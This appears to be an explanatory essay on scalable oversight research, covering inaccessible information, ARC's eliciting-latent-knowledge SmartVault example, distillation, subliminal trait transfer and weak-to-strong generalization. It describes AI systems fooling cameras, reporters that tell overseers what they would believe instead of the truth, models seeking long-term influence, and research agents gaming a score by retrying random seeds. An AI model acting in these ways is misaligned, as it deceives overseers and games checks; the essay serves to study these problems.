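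This shows where the missing knowledge would matter but gives no example of it. Christiano said he did not expect to give enough examples, and that the post was mainly a record of his thinking. A commenter on *Introduction to inaccessible information* said that examples are hard to give partly because people cannot name information that does not fit human ways of understanding the world. Later researchers worked with imaginary cases such as the SmartVault, a guarded room whose cameras can be fooled.

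### An invented example with numbers

In the earlier example of the contract lawyer, suppose the question is whether a contract will lead to a lawsuit within five years, and there is a large archive of old contracts with known outcomes. All the figures in this example are invented.

- A model trained directly on the outcomes is right in 92% of new cases.
- An amplified overseer, the lawyer with her hundred copies, uses only reasons that somebody can state and is right in 80%.
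- A distilled agent trained on her answers is right in about 80%.

Many weak cues could together account for the twelve-point gap. Suppose the outcome-trained model also uses cues such as the spacing of deadlines or the order of minor clauses, each of which points to the right answer 52% of the time. If the cues are independent of one another and of the lawyer's reasons, fewer than a thousand of them are enough to raise accuracy from 80% to 92%. The lawyer would first have to think of checking a particular cue, and would then need its record over about 2,500 contracts to distinguish it from chance with any confidence.

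Training fails to give the distilled agent the extra knowledge and also penalises the agent for using it. The lawyer is wrong on 200 of 1,000 contracts and the outcome-trained model is wrong on 80, so they must disagree on at least 120. A student that gave the outcome-trained model's answers would match the lawyer's labels at most 88% of the time, while a student that copied her mistakes could match them all. The student's accuracy is approximately rather than exactly 80%, because distillation adds some errors and may average out some of the lawyer's random ones.

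Training on the outcomes easily fixes this case. The lawyer could also keep the outcome-trained model as a tool and consult it about lawsuits. Lawsuit outcomes are accessible information, and using a forecaster with a good record is consistent with Christiano's argument.

She runs into a problem when she asks something that no archive records, such as whether the contract really serves her client. The weak cues may bear on that question too. Perhaps many of them are traces of one party having bullied the other in negotiation, and the model represents this because it helps to predict lawsuits. But without recorded answers she cannot train the model on the question, and if she rewards it for plausible answers, she is back to choosing between M* and BAD without a score that separates them.

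In an earlier exchange on overseeing capable agents, a reader asked Christiano why the overseer could not have access to all the past training data. He agreed that with this access the problem was not obviously impossible. But gradient descent adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever way helps fit the data, and he saw no guarantee that an overseer's explicit methods would recover everything it had found.

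### How much goes unsaid?

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures a real counterpart to the invented gap, though it concerns people's tastes. The paper uses 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as which papers won prizes and which jokes readers voted for. For each of 42 tasks, it compares three predictors of these judgements. The first uses only checks that a program can run. The second also uses written criteria, which a language model applies to each text. The third learns directly from the texts and the judgements.

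In code, mathematics, journalism and law, stated criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the full model could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. Better criteria might always be found, so the researchers estimated how much they could add, based on how often new ones were still turning up and how much the latest had added. Even with this allowance, a gap remained between the criteria and the full model in every field.

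These percentages do not confirm the 92 and 80, because they are not accuracies. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, only that they ruled out several other explanations. Another finding bears directly on distillation. The more weight a preference model gave to the stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference it lost, and the reverse did not happen.

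Others can sometimes state what an expert leaves unsaid. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used language models to extract experts' unstated knowledge from records of their conversations. The extracted knowledge improved later responses more than the experts' own explanations did, and it also helped novices. An overseer with a model like that could state more than she could alone, and Christiano's later remedy, imitative generalisation, depends on finding such statements. But experts in conversation use words and concepts that other people share, and a model's thousand weak cues may not be expressible in those terms.

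There is also a general reason to expect the gap between people and AI to consist largely of learned facts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe that theorists of scalable oversight have mostly assumed that AI is ahead in computation. Lechner and colleagues think this unlikely, because no physical computer is expected to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems efficiently. When an AI system seems to solve such a problem efficiently, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. If they are right, theorems showing that a slow judge can supervise a fast debater address the smaller part of the problem.

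### When missing knowledge becomes dangerous

An assistant that leaves out some of what it could know is disappointing but not catastrophic. Christiano argued that this omission becomes a safety problem when people care about inaccessible facts, those facts give an advantage to whoever can use them, and some AI systems can use them to gain influence.

Christiano thought people plainly do care about things they cannot check. They want to be safe, not just to have cameras that show nothing wrong. Even money in the bank may be harder to check than it looks. A customer can read her statement, but she cares about who really controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend the money. If a lot is going on that people cannot check, someone or something may be manipulating the indicators they can check.

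Christiano imagined a company that tests every decision against metrics that are easy to measure. Everything else would deteriorate. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would soon be unable to hire. He feared that people who rely on easily measured goals would lose to AI systems that can take the whole situation into account, much as this company would lose to its rivals.

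In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that people cannot understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse to act on anything they don't understand and permanently give up a large range of things that the AI could do for them. He said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, because those who take their time fall behind those who don't. He guessed that without this pressure the problem might be a third as large, with some of it remaining because most people want to be richer soon anyway.

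The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose trainers reward a system for its score over the next 50 minutes, and its predictions happen to carry over to the next 50 years. It could then plan for its score over those 50 years using everything it knows, including what it cannot tell anyone. Any accessible long-term goal that influence helps to achieve is enough for things to go badly, whether the goal is a running score or a number of paperclips. People do well only if one particular quantity is accessible, namely how good a situation really is for them.

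A later reviewer of the argument doubted that unlocking inaccessible information would make amplification and debate competitive. Amplification relies on what a person would conclude after long thought, and debate on what would convince a judge, while a system that pursues its own goal directly needs to work out neither. The reviewer thought that safety probably always reduces performance, so any method of unlocking the information would either reduce it in a new way or open a new way to attack the system. The reviewer hoped for a period in which aligned superhuman systems exist and dangerous ones do not, long enough to prepare a defence. The view that safety always reduces performance is a conjecture, and it does not challenge the claim that some knowledge is never produced. If it is correct, though, unlocking that knowledge would not be enough to make the methods competitive, and people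 would also have to coordinate.

Christiano still called iterated amplification by far the best concrete alignment strategy to scale up, and he told Wei Dai that the post did not mean he had become more pessimistic. He thought the remaining difficulty was easier to see because amplification deals with other gaps between people and the systems they train, such as speed and size. He knew of no approach that made progress on this difficulty, so he did not regard it as specific to amplification. But he saw a significant chance that the eventual solution would look nothing like amplification or debate.

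Five years later, the concern appeared in a major developer's own plans. In a short passage of the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss inferences without succinct justification, their name for reasons that an AI cannot put into words but that they still want oversight to cover. These include statistical correlations and concepts that an AI can learn by experience but nobody can describe briefly. Shah and colleagues note that most oversight methods rely on an AI explaining itself, but they do not suggest there how to manage without an explanation. Of the methods they discuss, they plan to concentrate on debate.

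## The SmartVault case: when learning from data is cheaper than explaining

Christiano's 2020 argument had no worked example of knowledge that never reaches the overseer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave one. In it, the overseer lacks a simple fact, whether a diamond is still in a room. The title, shortened to ELK, became the name for the problem of training a model to report facts that it relies on but never outputs.

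### The diamond and the camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it for her. The system's central component is a *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted videos, a reward model learns from their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video the reward model rates highest.

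People rate the video rather than the actions, because many of the actions are too complicated to follow. One sequence might trap a thief, while another might let him leave with the diamond after placing a photograph of it in front of the camera. Both end in a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so both get the same rating. The owner could install more cameras or send someone to check, but a capable enough system might fool those cameras too, and might incapacitate the visitor and forge his report.

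The predictor still has to predict the video accurately. If the camera will keep showing a diamond only because of the photograph, some part of the predictor's computation must reflect the photograph. This is roughly what Christiano and colleagues mean when they say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but one sign they look for is a feature of the computation that tracks the fact and improves the predictions by doing so.

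Developers therefore add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, she rejects the plan without needing to understand how the theft would have worked.

To train the reporter, developers need questions with known answers. They can put a weak AI in charge of the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and have people label what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would fit those labels. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's computation that represents the diamond and translates it into terms people understand. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude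 from the actions and the video, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | "Is the diamond there?" (translator) | "Is the diamond there?" (simulator) | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters get the same score in training, so training isn't guaranteed to produce the translator. The simulator closely resembles the instrumental policy and also benefits from any labelling mistakes it can predict.

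### From better labels to better-informed people

ARC searches for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker tries to describe a possible world where that method produces a bad reporter. A single plausible case defeats the proposal, even if the case is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another. In the cases they describe, both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Real models are messier, but the researchers doubt that this would make honesty easier to train.

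The builder can start by taking labels from the person who operated the vault instead of from an observer. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the label wrong. But the breaker can propose a more thorough simulator that checks all hundred, as a very patient person would. This simulator matches the operator's labels but still fails if the SmartVault exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

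The obvious remedy is to teach people about the transistors. AI assistants trained by debate or amplification could propose hypotheses, help with experiments and explain the results, so that the operator could use the transistor trick herself and label the outcome correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume that the training works and that the assistants describe their findings as honestly as their abilities, time and resources allow. They set aside everything else that might go wrong with either method to see whether a difficulty would remain.

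### Learning to predict and learning to explain

They conclude that one would, because gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Science, in the broad sense they use, changes people's picture of the world in steps that people understand. Gradient descent doesn't have to do this, so there is no particular reason the two should need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. For some facts about transistors, adjusting billions of numbers may take far less work than finding the explanation and teaching it to someone.

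Christiano and colleagues draw a comparison with AlphaFold, the protein-folding system. Developers could train a more powerful version that only predicts shapes, or a model that can also break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining model could plausibly cost much more. Biologists might then get excellent predictions from networks they understood nothing about, except that the predictions were good. This is an intuition, and Christiano and colleagues don't estimate either cost.

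The extra computation matters because "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" requires a solution to take about as much computation to train as the original system, run about as fast and predict about as well. Under that limit, the assistants may run out of computation before they have taught people everything the predictor has learned. The breaker then describes a simulator that reasons as well as it can with people's improved but incomplete understanding. As far as the people and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. It fails later, when the SmartVault tampers with the camera in a way the assistants never got to.

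Suppose, for illustration, that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, that a competitive method may add at most 10, and that teaching people everything the predictor has learned takes 500. A developer who uses 600 units gets a strong predictor and correct labels. A developer limited to 110 can keep the strong predictor and accept a reporter with gaps or, if explaining what a predictor has learned always takes five times as much computation as training it, use 18 units to train a much weaker predictor and 90 to explain everything it has learned.

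So the counterexample shows that debate and amplification could fail to be competitive. In a plausible world, both methods work exactly as intended and still can't produce an honest reporter using only slightly more resources than the predictor needs. The counterexample does not show that either method gives wrong answers when resources are unlimited. In the invented case, 500 units of explanation are enough to produce correct labels for the transistor trick. This conclusion is weaker than Christiano's 2020 claim that there is some knowledge that amplification never produces.

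A builder could try to challenge even the weaker claim by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues accepted that a good argument of this kind would undermine the counterexample, but they did not see how to make one. They also thought that people might understand a finished model much faster than they could have built it. They imagined aliens giving us running code that simulates our universe. Civilisation might need tens of thousands of years to work out the universe's rules from scratch, but people who could examine the code might match its parts to familiar things in a few years.

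### Looking for a reason to prefer the translator

The owner only needs to know whether the diamond is in the vault, and the direct translator can give her that answer without teaching her about transistors or any other physics. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a way, other than the score, to make training select the translator.

A penalty on complexity favors the translator only while its dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones is simpler than the simulator's model of how a person thinks. The dictionary can grow with the predictor but the model of a person does not, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favors the simulator. A penalty on slow answers can fail in the same way, unless the training questions make human reasoning very hard to imitate.

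"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator needs the finished video. The breaker's counterexample is a careful thief who rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if he is sure nobody will notice. The predictor can now compute what the owner will believe before it computes whether he steals anything, so a reporter can answer sooner by giving her belief.

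None of these penalties worked in every case the researchers could imagine, although some made the simulator's job harder. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. The researchers had a less demanding plan for an emergency in which someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters, distrust any plan that even one reporter flagged, and use debate and amplification as far as they could.

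### Paying for the explanation

In 2022, a reader who had expected a fundamental flaw in debate and amplification was surprised to find only an objection about computation, and became more hopeful about both methods. The reader also thought the SmartVault was an odd example for this objection, because having the cheapest vault doesn't help an owner who has lost her diamond, and it doesn't matter to her if a neighbour protects his for less.

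The reader first suggested using enough debate or amplification for the reporter to keep up with the predictor. This should work on ARC's own assumptions, because once people understand everything the predictor has learned, even a good simulation of their judgement will report the theft. It would take the 500 units in the invented example, and a developer would have to repeat the process for each better predictor.

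It is also hard to know when to stop putting in more effort. A reporter with gaps appears to get every training question right, so a developer can't detect the gaps from its score. The developer could check whether the assisted people predict new footage as well as the predictor does. If they do worse, they are missing something, but the developer can't tell from this check whether what they are missing has anything to do with tampering.

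Alternatively, the developer could train the acting system by having debaters argue over each proposed sequence of actions. Nobody would have to explain a stronger system after the fact, but the vault could perform worse. It could take only actions whose merits a debater can explain to the judge, so it would give up any defence that works for reasons nobody can state. If the debaters consult a predictor trained on footage, the judge also has to decide whether to believe their claims about events off camera, which is the ELK problem again.

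Whether these drawbacks are tolerable depends on who else is using AI. An owner who faces ordinary burglars can pay six times as much or accept a less inventive vault. If the burglars plan with the strongest AI available, they may be able to steal the diamond from a vault without incomprehensible defences, so protecting it depends partly on competitiveness. Christiano and colleagues worry that, beyond this example, choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results will be very effective, and that someone will build systems that do it despite the risk. An enforceable agreement among developers would reduce the pressure to build such systems.

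*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* attributes to some optimists a plan to train only weaker systems, on tasks that people can break down and understand, and have those systems help solve the rest of the problem. The SmartVault counterexample threatens this plan only if explaining already takes far more resources than predicting at that level of ability. Needing 20% more would be manageable and needing a thousand times more would not, but the SmartVault argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

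### ARC's bet on the cost of explanations

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as sensible philosophy that was hard to turn into experiments on current models. By late 2025 ARC had moved on to different work, and had spent the past year on what it calls the matching sampling principle. Researchers usually estimate how a network behaves by running it on many sample inputs. According to the principle, every type of network has a method that does at least as well, on average over random networks of that type, by analysing the network's workings instead.

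*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's 2026 agenda, describes the purpose of this work. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for a test in which it does, and then train the model to lower that estimate. It plans to watch training and record new structure as it appears, because a finished network's workings could in principle be hidden from any practical analysis. The researcher hopes the extra work would be manageable. ARC's earlier approach to ELK was to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. That work is mostly on hold, and the researcher can't say how such detection would be done.

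In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano takes up the 2021 question of whether explaining a behaviour is harder than learning it from data. He thinks it very likely that everything neural networks do has a good explanation. ARC is also betting that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so that gradient descent could search for the explanation too. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50". If ARC is right, the main premise of the SmartVault counterexample fails, at least for ARC's kind of explanation. These explanations are mathematical objects for estimating what a model will do, and ARC does not expect them to take the form of sentences. The owner might learn from them that her vault is likely to deceive her, but they would not give a debater an argument to make or an overseer a subanswer to pass on.

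ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies, and it is prepared to drop any method that scales worse than training. Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. A limited effort at explanation could also miss the part that matters. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), by a former ARC researcher, points out that such an effort must reliably cover any scheming by the model without being wasted on all the other details that, like scheming, do nothing for the model's performance. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

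Christiano describes ARC's work as a backup in case more ordinary methods fail. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He writes that even optimists typically expect methods for preventing malicious behaviour to fail once people with access to untrusted advice cannot recognise such behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. He does not know how capable AI would have to be for that to happen.

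## What a student model does and does not inherit from its teacher's answers

Whether Christiano's 2020 argument holds for a distilled agent, or student, depends on whether the student was pretrained. A student with random initial weights, like X in the 2018 experiment, can learn only from the training questions and the teacher's answers. A pretrained student has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, perhaps including facts that the teacher never stated, but it may not use or report those facts after training has rewarded it for matching a teacher who didn't. Developers today almost always start from pretrained models, but the effect of missing answers is easiest to see in a model that starts with random weights.

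### A fresh student and a bilingual one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, wanted to remove dangerous abilities from models, so they hoped for the loss that worries Christiano. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then applied unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning that stops a model from showing an ability. One of their three methods trains the model to give nearly equal probability to every possible next word in a Korean text while still predicting English well.

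The unlearned model became the teacher. A student with the same architecture and random initial weights learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than the teacher's words alone.

Lee and colleagues then tried to restore the Korean ability by training each model briefly on Korean text, at several learning rates, and recording the fastest recovery. The unlearned teacher recovered quickly, so unlearning had only suppressed the ability. The students recovered much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model never trained on Korean. An experiment that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction had similar results. The exception was a teacher that still got 6.8% of the problems it was meant to unlearn right, compared with 1.3% for the best teacher. Its student was less resistant to relearning.

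Another experiment is more relevant to pretrained students. The teacher had never seen Korean, and its two students were a fresh model and the original bilingual model. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly on English and Korean text, so nobody could have told them apart by their answers. But with a little training on Korean, the bilingual student quickly regained its ability, while the fresh student learned about as slowly as the teacher.

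If the overseer in iterated amplification never uses a fact, a student trained from scratch will lack it, as Christiano expected, but a pretrained student may keep it and behave as though it had lost it. The knowledge may then be recoverable later, but the distilled agent may also have abilities that never appeared in the answers its overseer approved. Lee and colleagues could recover the Korean because they had Korean text to train on, whereas nobody has such examples for the knowledge that Christiano worried about.

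Starting afresh is also expensive, because the student has to go through something like pretraining again. Lee and colleagues tried a cheaper option, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

θ(student) = (1 − α) θ(teacher) + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger α removes more of the hidden ability but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation. In a more realistic test on Gemma-2-2B, with much less training relative to the model's original data, the student scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. A developer who repeated this in every round of amplification would use most of a training run's computation each time and end up with a model that has less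 general knowledge than its competitors.

### Traits that travel through lists of numbers

A student can also acquire traits that nobody could find in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as wolves, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples without mentioning wolves. Then they ask the student for its favourite animal. In one of the paper's setups, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

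In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model and failed when they had started from different random weights. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from weights θ₀, and fine-tuning then moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how the output responds to a small change in each weight. A training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by about

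η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive step size. The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. To a first approximation, then, the step never takes the student against the direction in which the teacher moved, even if the input is a list of numbers and Δ encodes a love of wolves. If the student started from other weights, the calculation gives no such guarantee, because Δ need not mean the same thing in its network.

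Researchers disagree about how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share a starting point, because the teacher acts much like a random network when it turns a bias into numbers, and only a near-copy can reverse the process. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences also pass between models with different starting points, though usually much more weakly when the student trains on numbers. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, counted how many beat every control, and measured how much the probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal rose in those students.

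| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

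The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. But when students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, a preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and starting from the same model as the teacher gave no consistent advantage. This was partly because those probabilities still included the animal's name as a possible next word. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal, transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared, while some transfer within the same model remained.

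Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing, and that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with all weights trained, in a model about a fortieth of the size. They also found that a student taken from very early in pretraining acquired almost nothing, even from teachers with strong preferences. So a nearly untrained student seems to be bad at picking up hidden traits too, which fits Lee and colleagues' results.

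For iterated amplification, this is mainly a threat to faithful distillation. A person who writes answers shares no initial weights with the student, but most of the training data comes from H′, the model that imitates her. A developer today might well build H′ and the student from the same pretrained model. A quirk that H′ picked up in fine-tuning could then pass to the student through answers that look harmless to every reviewer, and this could perhaps happen again in the next round.

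Useful knowledge might pass the same way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that earlier experiments have transferred capabilities as well as preferences, including predicting the outputs of a randomly initialised network. So an answer that never states a fact can still carry some trace of it. This doesn't help an overseer much, because the overseer cannot choose what is transferred or check what the student has picked up. The transfer also carries the differences between teacher and student, and if the helpers in amplification are copies of the model the student starts from, they have no pretrained knowledge that the student lacks.

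### When the student does better than its teacher

Pretrained students do sometimes use knowledge that their teacher lacks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by letting a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a much stronger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

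PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. In the invented contract example, the lawyer is right 80% of the time and the outcome-trained model 92%, so a student trained on the lawyer's answers with a PGR of 0.5 would be right 86% of the time.

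That is roughly what happened on ordinary language tasks, where a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when the training objective also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even against the labels. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students usually recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the task closest to an overseer's job. At that rate, the lawyer's student would be right 81.2% of the time.

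Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the strong model already represents the task well, so the labels only need to indicate which of its concepts the trainers mean. If so, a student with a good concept of truth may learn to apply it more easily than it learns a weak supervisor's particular mistakes. Larger students did copy the mistakes less often than smaller ones.

There are several reasons not to expect as much from iterated amplification.

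- *More training can remove the gain.* Given unlimited labels, a student should learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly, which makes PGR zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this even within a single pass through the data, as accuracy rose and then fell when the supervisor was much weaker. In iterated amplification, H′ can supply labels almost without limit.
- *Human mistakes may be easier to copy.* A small model's errors are odd and unfamiliar, whereas a very capable model will probably have a detailed idea of how people think. It could then learn to predict the overseer's judgement, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault case.
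- *People had already written down much of the knowledge.* GPT-4's training text contained plenty of human-level work on tasks like these. Knowledge that a model learned from data and that nobody has ever expressed may be harder to draw out.

The last of these matters most for Christiano's argument. The experiments show a student going beyond what its supervisor knows, but mostly to knowledge that some person had already described. They provide little evidence about knowledge that consists of a thousand weak cues in the spacing of deadlines.

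Later work confirms that whether a student outperforms its supervisor depends heavily on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment using 154 checkpoints from one model's pretraining and 317 from another's as students, with supervisors of about a billion parameters. The task was to predict which replies people would judge more helpful or harmless. Students from the earliest checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors. Those from later checkpoints did, and their accuracy then levelled off with further pretraining.

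Yao and colleagues also prove a version of this for a highly simplified network, in which a basic statistical method replaces pretraining. A student that starts at random learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the truth improves until the upper bound on its error reaches a floor that includes the term 2φ²/μ². Here φ is the systematic bias in the supervisor's labels, and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the right answer. No amount of pretraining removes this term in this setting, but halving the supervisor's bias would cut it to a quarter. Amplification is therefore worth doing even if the student can outperform its teacher.

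### What the supervisor knows and the student doesn't

The supervisor may also have knowledge that the student lacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reran the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The strong students began at 75.1% accuracy, while their supervisors, which were smaller but had trained on the task, reached 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after learning from the supervisors, and 86.3% when trained on correct answers instead.

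The student was right 42.2% of the time on questions that its supervisor got right but the version of the strong model trained on correct answers got wrong. If the labels only drew out what the strong model already knew, the student should have done badly on these questions. It scored 71.9% on questions where the supervisor was wrong and the other version was right. Goel and colleagues conclude that the student both used its own knowledge and learned from its supervisor's. The 42.2% probably overstates how much it learned from the supervisor, because these tasks have only two possible answers and a student can be right by luck. Students also gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes, which is further evidence that they learned from their supervisors. This relationship was weaker but still present after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

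This is a reason to keep people on the team, since a person is likely to make different mistakes from a model. The rest of the team consists of copies of the model being trained, which are likely to share its mistakes. Using models from other developers might help, but Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Training on a weaker teacher's outputs can also make a stronger student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a student that solved 56.7% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and trained it to match the token probabilities of a smaller teacher that solved 51.3%. The student's score fell to about 50%. Burns and colleagues' students had received only a label for each question and needed to learn what the task was, whereas this student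 could already do the task and was trained to copy the weaker model's choice of every word.

Feng and colleagues had a better use for the same teacher, which had improved from 28.5% through reinforcement learning. They compared it with its earlier self and rewarded the student according to

log π(after) − log π(before),

which is positive for a word that the teacher's training had made more likely and negative for one it had made less likely. The student then rose to 63.1%, well above the teacher. In iterated amplification, a student that knows things the team can't express might likewise do better to learn only how the overseer's involvement changed the answers, instead of copying them. Feng and colleagues did not test that, and their teacher had learned from problems with checkable solutions.

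### Can better training methods close the gap?

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap between a small supervisor and a larger student. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding.

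The researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the model improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, a score that depends on the correct answers. They sometimes exploited this, for instance by trying random seeds until one scored well. An overseer who didn't have the correct answers could not compute the score, so she would have to use a method developed on other questions and hope it worked on hers.

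*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a limit of repeated training. A model was trained in a loop to write small text-editing programs, without help from a person or a stronger model. An exact interpreter helped generate the training examples and checked the answers. The model improved from round to round, but the improvement never accelerated, and with enough attempts per problem the original model overtook the trained one in every run. The loop had made rare solutions common without adding new ones. Amplification could do better, because an overseer can combine several answers into one that no single attempt would produce. But an overseer judging contracts would not have the perfect checker that this loop had.

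*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) reports the experiment closest to a full round of supervised distillation. Two models argue for and against an answer to a science question, a weak model reads their final arguments and labels the answer, and a strong student trains on the labels. The debate helps the weak model oversee the student, but the overseer is still a model rather than a person, and the student does not go on to help label the next round.

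None of these experiments runs the whole of iterated amplification with a human overseer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among methods proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks, and there still seems to be no published test at the end of 2026. Such a test would need people to direct copies of a model over several rounds, on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the people cannot work out. The experimenters could train a fresh student and a pretrained one on the same answers, then compare both with a model trained on correct answers. If the pretrained student fell short, briefly training it on correct answers, like Lee and colleagues' Korean lessons, could help show whether it had lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

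## The debate game, and the arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In amplification, the overseer hears only about what she or her helpers think to ask. Debate rewards an opponent for raising facts they might not ask about. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, arrived at the game while trying to understand amplification better, and they expected the two methods to be similarly powerful in theory. In practice, it matters who chooses which part of a problem a person looks at, especially if that part contains something the model would otherwise leave out.

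### The rules

Two debaters each answer the question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then picks the winner according to instructions, for example by choosing whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters are usually copies of one model and may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, developers can use the opening answers without running the debate.

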